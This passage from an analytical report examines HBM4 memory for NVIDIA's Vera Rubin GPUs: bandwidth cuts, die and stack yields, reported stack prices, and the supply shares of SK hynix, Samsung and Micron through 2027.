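An obvious guess is that too few stacks could run reliably at 10.7 Gbps, so NVIDIA accepted a lower speed to get more of them. The reports of redesigns and setbacks fit that guess. Rubin's 19.2 TB/s is also slightly below AMD's 19.6 TB/s, which NVIDIA had supposedly set out to beat, so NVIDIA probably didn't lower the speed by choice.

However, the memory may not have been the only limit. In the same revision, NVIDIA cut the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between its GPUs, by 17%, from 3.6 to 3 TB/s. NVLink doesn't run through the HBM, so a shortage of fast memory would not explain that cut. A limit on power or signal quality in the GPU could explain both cuts. NVIDIA also raised the bandwidth of the network between racks by 12.5% in that revision.

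TrendForce's 11 Gbps figure was a requirement for the memory, while 9.4 Gbps is the speed at which the finished system uses it. A customer can ask for faster parts than it needs, to leave a margin for heat and ageing, so the lower number does not prove that NVIDIA relaxed its requirements for suppliers.

### What the yield figures measure

Yield is the share of manufactured units that work, and it largely determines how much HBM4 a maker can supply from a given factory. In April 2026, the Korean newspaper Chosun Biz estimated that fewer than 60% of the DRAM dies Samsung made for HBM4 worked, according to TrendForce. Samsung was aiming for 80%, which the industry generally regards as the level of a mature process. By August, its HBM4 yield was close to 80%, according to *Samsung HBM4 yield nears 80%* (Wang, 2026).

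There is less evidence about SK hynix's yield. The company reportedly said in October 2026 that its yield had exceeded its internal plan, and a November report put it above 70%. Neither claim is well documented, and the first is hard to interpret without knowing the plan's target.

Samsung's April figure was a die yield, the share of DRAM dies that work when they come off the wafer. It isn't directly comparable with a stack yield, the share of finished stacks that work, so it doesn't show that Samsung is ahead by ten points. Makers discard bad dies before stacking, so a low die yield wastes silicon but doesn't directly ruin stacks. Assembly causes further losses, and Chosun Biz's sources said that Samsung's overall yield could drop again at that stage.

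An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose that 60% of a maker's dies work, and that 80% of its finished 12-high stacks do. For each good stack, the maker has to produce

12 ÷ (0.60 × 0.80) = 25 DRAM dies.

If the die yield rises to 80%, the number of dies needed per good stack falls to about 19, even though the stack yield hasn't changed. If another maker had a die yield of 80% and a stack yield of 70%, it would need about 21 dies per good stack and could truthfully publish either yield. Comparing its 70% stack yield with a competitor's 80% die yield wouldn't show which maker was more efficient.

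Yield also depends on what the customer will accept. According to Digital Today, a maker must count a physically sound part as defective if it misses the customer's criteria, and may be unable to sell it to anyone else. A stack that runs reliably at 10 Gbps would pass a test at 9.5 Gbps but fail one at 11 Gbps. If NVIDIA did lower its requirement along with Rubin's bandwidth, its suppliers' yields would have risen without any improvement in manufacturing. Yields from April and November may therefore differ partly because the test changed.

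### The doubts of late 2026

Rumours of a further Rubin delay circulated in July, just after SK hynix's shipments had reportedly begun. NVIDIA denied them and said its chip roadmap was intact (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*). A week later its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, but did not address the rumour that NVIDIA had moved Kyber, a later rack, from 2027 to 2028 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). NVIDIA had planned Kyber for Rubin Ultra, which uses HBM4E, so a Kyber delay would have little effect on demand for HBM4 in 2026.

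In August NVIDIA was starting to ship Vera Rubin systems and expected to sell $20 billion of them in its third quarter, about a fifth of its data-centre revenue, according to *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* (Tom's Hardware).

Worries about SK hynix itself came in October, when the Korean outlet Dealsite, citing people in the equipment industry, reported that the company was pushing some orders for HBM4 stacking and packaging equipment from the second half of 2026 into 2027. According to Zhang (张) in *SK海力士HBM4后道设备订单推迟至明年，扩产节奏低于预期*, SK hynix had already placed most of its HBM4 equipment orders for the year, but some suppliers had not heard its investment plans for 2027, and Dealsite's sources could not confirm that the machines already delivered were running at full capacity.

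Some investors linked the deferrals to quality problems in the HBM4 that SK hynix was supplying to its main customer. Ryu Hyung-keun, an analyst at Daishin Securities, called this worry excessive. Ryu said some problems might have occurred in the later production steps, but considered them solvable and saw no reason yet to discuss compensation.

SK hynix may also have deferred the orders to invest more in ordinary DRAM, whose prices were rising. One equipment-industry source said that the company had moved some of its investment there, and it planned to give ordinary DRAM priority in the first clean room of its new factory in Yongin. If a maker earns more from ordinary memory, it has a reason to delay HBM equipment even if its existing equipment works. Zhang found no direct evidence linking the orders to a technical fault.

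NVIDIA's shipments are better evidence on supply as a whole. Park (박, 2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that on 1 December Ian Buck, NVIDIA's vice president for large-scale computing, said the company was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. If these are all NVL72 racks, with 576 stacks each, 1,000 racks a month require 576,000 stacks, or 6.9 million working DRAM dies. NVIDIA could not have reached that rate if HBM4 were still held up in qualification, or if Rubin as a whole had been delayed until 2027.

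The figure is less informative about SK hynix because it covers stacks from all of NVIDIA's suppliers, and Samsung was expanding its deliveries at the same time. The suppliers also shipped the stacks in those racks some time before the racks themselves shipped. If SK hynix had quality problems in the autumn, Samsung's deliveries or existing stock could have covered the shortfall.

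## What does HBM4 cost, and who supplies it?

SK hynix reportedly agreed to sell its first 12-high HBM4 stacks to NVIDIA for about $550 each. For 2027, its reported price is roughly $900 to $1,150. SK hynix has confirmed that it settled 2027 prices with its main customers but gave no figures, so all the dollar amounts come from unnamed sources or analysts. The company still earned half of all HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, though Samsung was catching up quickly.

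### The price of a stack

The first price for HBM4 appeared in November 2025, when the Korean outlet Dealsite reported that SK hynix and NVIDIA had agreed on a figure in the mid-$500s, compared with the mid-$300s for SK hynix's 12-high HBM3E (TrendForce, *Samsung Reportedly Targets HBM4 Price Parity with SK hynix*, 2025). *Samsung races to seal HBM4 deal with Nvidia* (Wang and Chen, 2025) attributes the same price to another Korean outlet, Seoul Economy News, though the two outlets may have relied on the same sources. An article reposted by Tiger Brokers gives $560 and says NVIDIA resisted the increase at first.

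Dealsite also reported that SK hynix's production costs had risen by about 30%, largely because TSMC makes the base die. If the price rose by more than half, SK hynix was earning more per stack than it had on HBM3E.

Samsung had been selling HBM3E for about 30% less than SK hynix, but it wanted to match SK hynix's price for HBM4. By February 2026 its HBM4 stacks cost around $700, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Samsung Is More Expensive"...Nvidia Activates Two-Track HBM4 Strategy*. The newspaper called this 20 to 30% more than HBM3E, but other reports put HBM3E in the mid-$300s, about half as much. The comparison may be with SK hynix's HBM4, since $700 is 25% more than its $560 price.

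Makers usually sell HBM under annual contracts, and they negotiated the 2027 contracts in the second half of 2026. Reports of these talks mostly give prices per gigabit. A 36 GB stack holds 288 gigabits, so $1 per gigabit equals $288 per stack.

In August, some in the market believed that SK hynix had given NVIDIA a steep discount, to the mid-to-high $2 range per gigabit, or $720 to $800 a stack. Park (박, 2026) reports in *HBM4 헐값이라더니* that memory-industry contacts at a California trade show gave the investment bank Cantor higher prices for SK hynix's memory, at $32 per gigabyte for NVIDIA, $36 for Broadcom and $40 for AMD. NVIDIA's price would be $4 per gigabit, or $1,152 a stack.

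In October, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나* (권, 2026) reported that SK hynix was renegotiating with some customers and that some of its HBM4 had risen to the low $3 range per gigabit, or about $900 a stack. This price covers only part of the volume, and the report names no customer, so it doesn't strictly contradict Cantor, but Cantor's lowest price is about a quarter higher.

Samsung asked for a higher price. On 2 October the Korean newspaper Maeil Business reported that Samsung was offering HBM4 for 2027 in the mid-to-high $4 range per gigabit, against about $1.50 for current HBM3E (Dong (董), *三星HBM4报价为HBM3E三倍*). The claim that HBM4 costs three times as much as HBM3E comes from these figures, which compare a 2027 offer with a 2026 price. TrendForce expects HBM3E to cost $2.30 to $2.50 per gigabit in 2027, which would make Samsung's HBM4 only about twice as expensive.

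On 28 October SK hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said the company had agreed 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers and that the terms reflected HBM4's higher value, as Park (박, 2026) reports in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료*. Samsung said the next day that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 at its target prices.

| Date of report | Seller and terms | Per stack | Eight-stack GPU | Status |
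|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | SK hynix to NVIDIA, mid-$500s | About $550 | About $4,400 | Reported, unnamed sources |
| February 2026 | Samsung | About $700 | About $5,600 | Reported, industry sources |
| August 2026 | SK hynix to NVIDIA, $32 per GB | $1,152 | $9,216 | Reported, Cantor's industry contacts |
| October 2026 | Samsung's offer for 2027, mid-to-high $4s per gigabit | $1,300–1,400 | $10,400–11,200 | Reported, unnamed sources |
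| October 2026 | SK hynix, some volume, low $3s per gigabit | About $900 | About $7,200 | Reported, analyst seminar |
| 28 October 2026 | SK hynix's 2027 terms | No figure | No figure | Agreement confirmed by SK hynix |

If the first price and Cantor's are both right, the memory cost for one Rubin GPU more than doubles, from $4,400 to $9,216, and the cost of the 576 stacks in a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack rises from about $317,000 to $664,000.

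Forecasts of the average HBM price in 2027 rose quickly too. In August Goldman Sachs expected $17 per gigabyte, up 44% from 2026, according to Money Today's *HBM and foundry prices also rise* (2026). Five weeks later TrendForce forecast a rise of 121%, to $3.84 per gigabit. Goldman's figure is equivalent to $2.13 per gigabit, so TrendForce's is 80% higher. Both averages cover all generations of HBM, so they are a poor guide to the price of HBM4 alone.

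### How ordinary DRAM pushes the price up

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. A wafer yields fewer gigabits of HBM than of ordinary DRAM, so HBM has to sell for more per gigabit to bring in the same revenue per wafer.

In 2026, HBM became less profitable than DDR5, the standard server memory. Some DDR5 prices had nearly quadrupled in a year, while annual contracts held HBM prices down. By the first quarter, a wafer used for 64 GB server modules brought in more revenue and profit than one used for HBM. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites an estimate that HBM's profitability was about 40 percentage points below DDR5's. In March, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the company's margins were higher outside HBM, according to TrendForce.

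At SK hynix's first reported price of $550 for 288 gigabits, HBM4, NVIDIA's most advanced memory, would have cost $1.91 per gigabit. That is unusually close to the average for all DRAM, including HBM, which the market research firm Counterpoint put at $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Phoenix (凤凰网), in *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

The makers could earn more by making less HBM, which gave them a strong position in the talks for 2027. Korean media were already reporting in June that SK hynix had slowed the conversion of production lines to HBM4 and was moving capacity to ordinary DRAM (Chiang, 2026, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push*). Kim expects the new terms to narrow the profitability gap significantly, which suggests that HBM will remain less profitable than ordinary DRAM.

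NVIDIA can probably afford HBM4's higher price. Fubon Research estimates that even if Rubin's HBM4 cost nearly twice as much as HBM3E, NVIDIA could keep a gross margin of 75 to 80% by raising system prices. Bloomberg reported in August that NVIDIA planned to charge over 15% more for its servers in early 2027.

### Samsung's entry into Rubin

Samsung gave NVIDIA engineering samples in September 2025 and began mass-production shipments in February 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Plants the HBM4 Flag First*. SK hynix reportedly began its own mass-production shipments to NVIDIA more than four months later. Samsung said on its earnings call that its third-quarter HBM4 revenue more than tripled from the previous quarter and made up about 60% of its HBM revenue, Kwon (권, 2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 물량 완판*.

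Bernstein, an investment bank, estimated that Samsung overtook SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion to SK hynix's $7.6 billion. Kwon (권, 2026) explains in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망* that Bernstein used Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages its HBM. This method is sensitive to timing because a shipment that leaves Korea in one quarter may not count as a sale until the next, and exports from SK hynix's regions nearly doubled in September alone.

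Bernstein and Counterpoint also disagree about the second quarter. Bernstein's growth rates of 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK hynix imply nearly equal second-quarter revenues of about $6.5 billion and $6.8 billion, respectively. Counterpoint put SK hynix's share of the market that quarter at 50% and Samsung's at 33%. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares would give SK hynix about 25% more revenue than Samsung in the third quarter.

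Samsung's own statement doesn't show whether it led the HBM market in the third quarter. Samsung had aimed for a share of that market equal to its share of all DRAM, and said in October that it appeared to have reached this in the third quarter. TrendForce put its DRAM share at 37.8%, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가* (Park [박], 2026). With 38% of HBM revenue, Samsung would lead only if Micron, which had 18% in the second quarter, had risen to at least 24%. Samsung could also have gone well past its target.

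### Micron's uncertain place

TrendForce reported that Micron shipped samples of its 36 GB, 12-high HBM4 on 10 June 2025, three months after SK hynix. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected NVIDIA to buy almost all its HBM4 from SK hynix and Samsung, and industry observers said Micron had struggled to meet NVIDIA's technical targets, according to Finviz's *AI Gold Rush Lets Samsung Demand Premium For HBM4 Chips*. In April, analysts still thought qualification problems could limit Micron's first HBM4 shipments.

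Tom's Hardware, however, reported in 2026 that Micron had started high-volume production of HBM4 for Vera Rubin. The reports are compatible, because a company can start production before it has large orders. Micron probably supplies some of Rubin's memory, but how much is unclear. Its share of total HBM revenue is a poor estimate, because that revenue includes HBM3E and sales to other customers.

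### Market shares

Forecasts made before SK hynix began volume shipments put its share of NVIDIA's HBM4 orders at 70%. That figure does not cover the whole HBM market. In June, The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race* gave a similar estimate of 60 to 70% of the HBM4 for Vera Rubin.

| What the share measures | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's HBM4 orders, forecast in February 2026 | About 70% | About 30% | Almost none |
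| HBM4 volume for Vera Rubin, estimated in June 2026 | 60–70% | Not given | Not given |
| All HBM revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| All HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% |
| All HBM volume, forecast for 2026 | 47% | 32% | 20% |
| All HBM volume, forecast for 2027 | 39% | 40% | 21% |

EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimates of the quarterly revenue shares for all three makers. The volume forecasts are from Counterpoint. UBS forecasts almost the same result for 2027, with 41% for Samsung and 39% for SK hynix. A gap of one or two points is too small to predict which company will lead, but in both forecasts SK hynix loses its large lead.

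Samsung's share of HBM4 revenue could be larger than its share of volume if it sells HBM4 at over $4 per gigabit while SK hynix sells some of its own in the low $3 range.

### How customers lock in supply

NVIDIA and SK hynix signed a multi-year technology agreement in June 2026. It covers memory for Vera Rubin and the use of NVIDIA's tools in SK hynix's chip design and factories. The companies disclosed no prices, capacity commitments or financial terms, and Samsung was still competing for HBM4 orders, according to WinBuzzer's *Nvidia and SK hynix Deepen AI Factory Memory Pact* (2026).

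The July announcement was much larger but less firm. NVIDIA and SK Group, the conglomerate that includes SK hynix, announced plans for a partnership worth more than $500 billion and signed letters of intent, which usually don't oblige anyone to buy (NVIDIA, 2026). The plans include a long-term memory partnership and a data centre of up to 2 gigawatts that SK Telecom would build with Vera Rubin systems. The announcement gives no separate amount for memory, so the $500 billion is not an order for HBM.

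SK hynix has long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies. These cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). The agreements usually run for five years, let prices move within an agreed range, and require deposits so that customers follow through.

In October SK hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, as Dong (董, 2026) reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. SK hynix was counting demand still under negotiation as well as signed agreements. It considers those talks very likely to end in orders, but customers have not yet committed to all of the output.

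It also said customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Real demand may be lower, because buyers in a shortage have reason to request more than they need or to ask several makers for the same memory.

### Shorter stacks for Rubin Ultra

NVIDIA originally announced Rubin Ultra with 1 TB of HBM4E in 16 stacks. By August 2026 it was reportedly testing versions with 192 or 256 GB, less than the 288 GB of the ordinary Rubin GPU. Some had fewer stacks or used HBM4, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* (2026), which cites The Information. TrendForce expected NVIDIA to consider 8-high and 12-high stacks of both HBM4 and HBM4E, citing tight DRAM supply and doubts about the qualification and yield of 12-high HBM4E.

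A GPU with eight 8-high stacks could have either of the reported capacities. It would have 192 GB with 3 GB dies (8 × 8 × 3) or 256 GB with 4 GB dies.

SK hynix said on its October call that the shorter stacks reflect scarce HBM, not the weaker demand investors feared, because customers want to build as many processors as they can from a limited supply. A GPU with eight 12-high stacks needs 96 DRAM dies, while one with eight 8-high stacks needs 64, so the same number of DRAM dies is enough for 50% more GPUs. Cantor's contacts similarly said that NVIDIA wanted to keep its shipments at about 15 million GPUs.

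Shorter stacks should also be easier to make. If each added die succeeds 98% of the time, as in the earlier invented example, 85% of 8-high stacks work, compared with 78% of 12-high ones. But each GPU still needs eight base dies, so building 50% more GPUs takes 50% more base dies and more assembly capacity. TrendForce expects 8-high stacks to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabyte because the cost of the base die is spread over less memory (Park [박], 2026, *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다*).

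At Cantor's $32 per gigabyte for 12-high HBM4, that premium would make a 24 GB stack cost $845 to $922. Eight of them would cost about $6,800 to $7,400, compared with $9,216 for eight 12-high stacks. NVIDIA would spend 20 to 27% less on HBM4 per GPU and get a third less memory.

An 8-high stack has the same 2048-bit interface as a taller one, so the bandwidth needn't fall, but each processor can hold less data. DeepSeek R1's 670 GB of weights would have fitted on one Rubin Ultra with 1 TB, but they need three GPUs with 256 GB each or four with 192 GB each. Either group would have only 98 GB left for users' conversations.

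SK hynix's supply plans include a possible move from 12-high HBM4 to 8-high HBM4E. It says larger-capacity dies would make up for much of the capacity lost by stacking fewer of them. Eight 4 GB dies hold 32 GB, 11% less than today's 36 GB stack. *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (Wang, 2026) reports that both companies are also preparing 8-high HBM4 and aim to begin volume shipments to NVIDIA in the second quarter of 2027.

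### Who can build AI processors

Only three companies make HBM4, and Samsung has already sold its HBM output for 2027. Large buyers can pay deposits and sign five-year contracts, which few start-ups can match. Larger buyers may also get lower prices. By Cantor's figures, NVIDIA pays SK hynix 20% less than AMD does. Chinese companies also face US export controls, which the Commerce Department introduced for HBM in December 2024. The controls restrict sales to China, including sales of stacks made in other countries with US technology.
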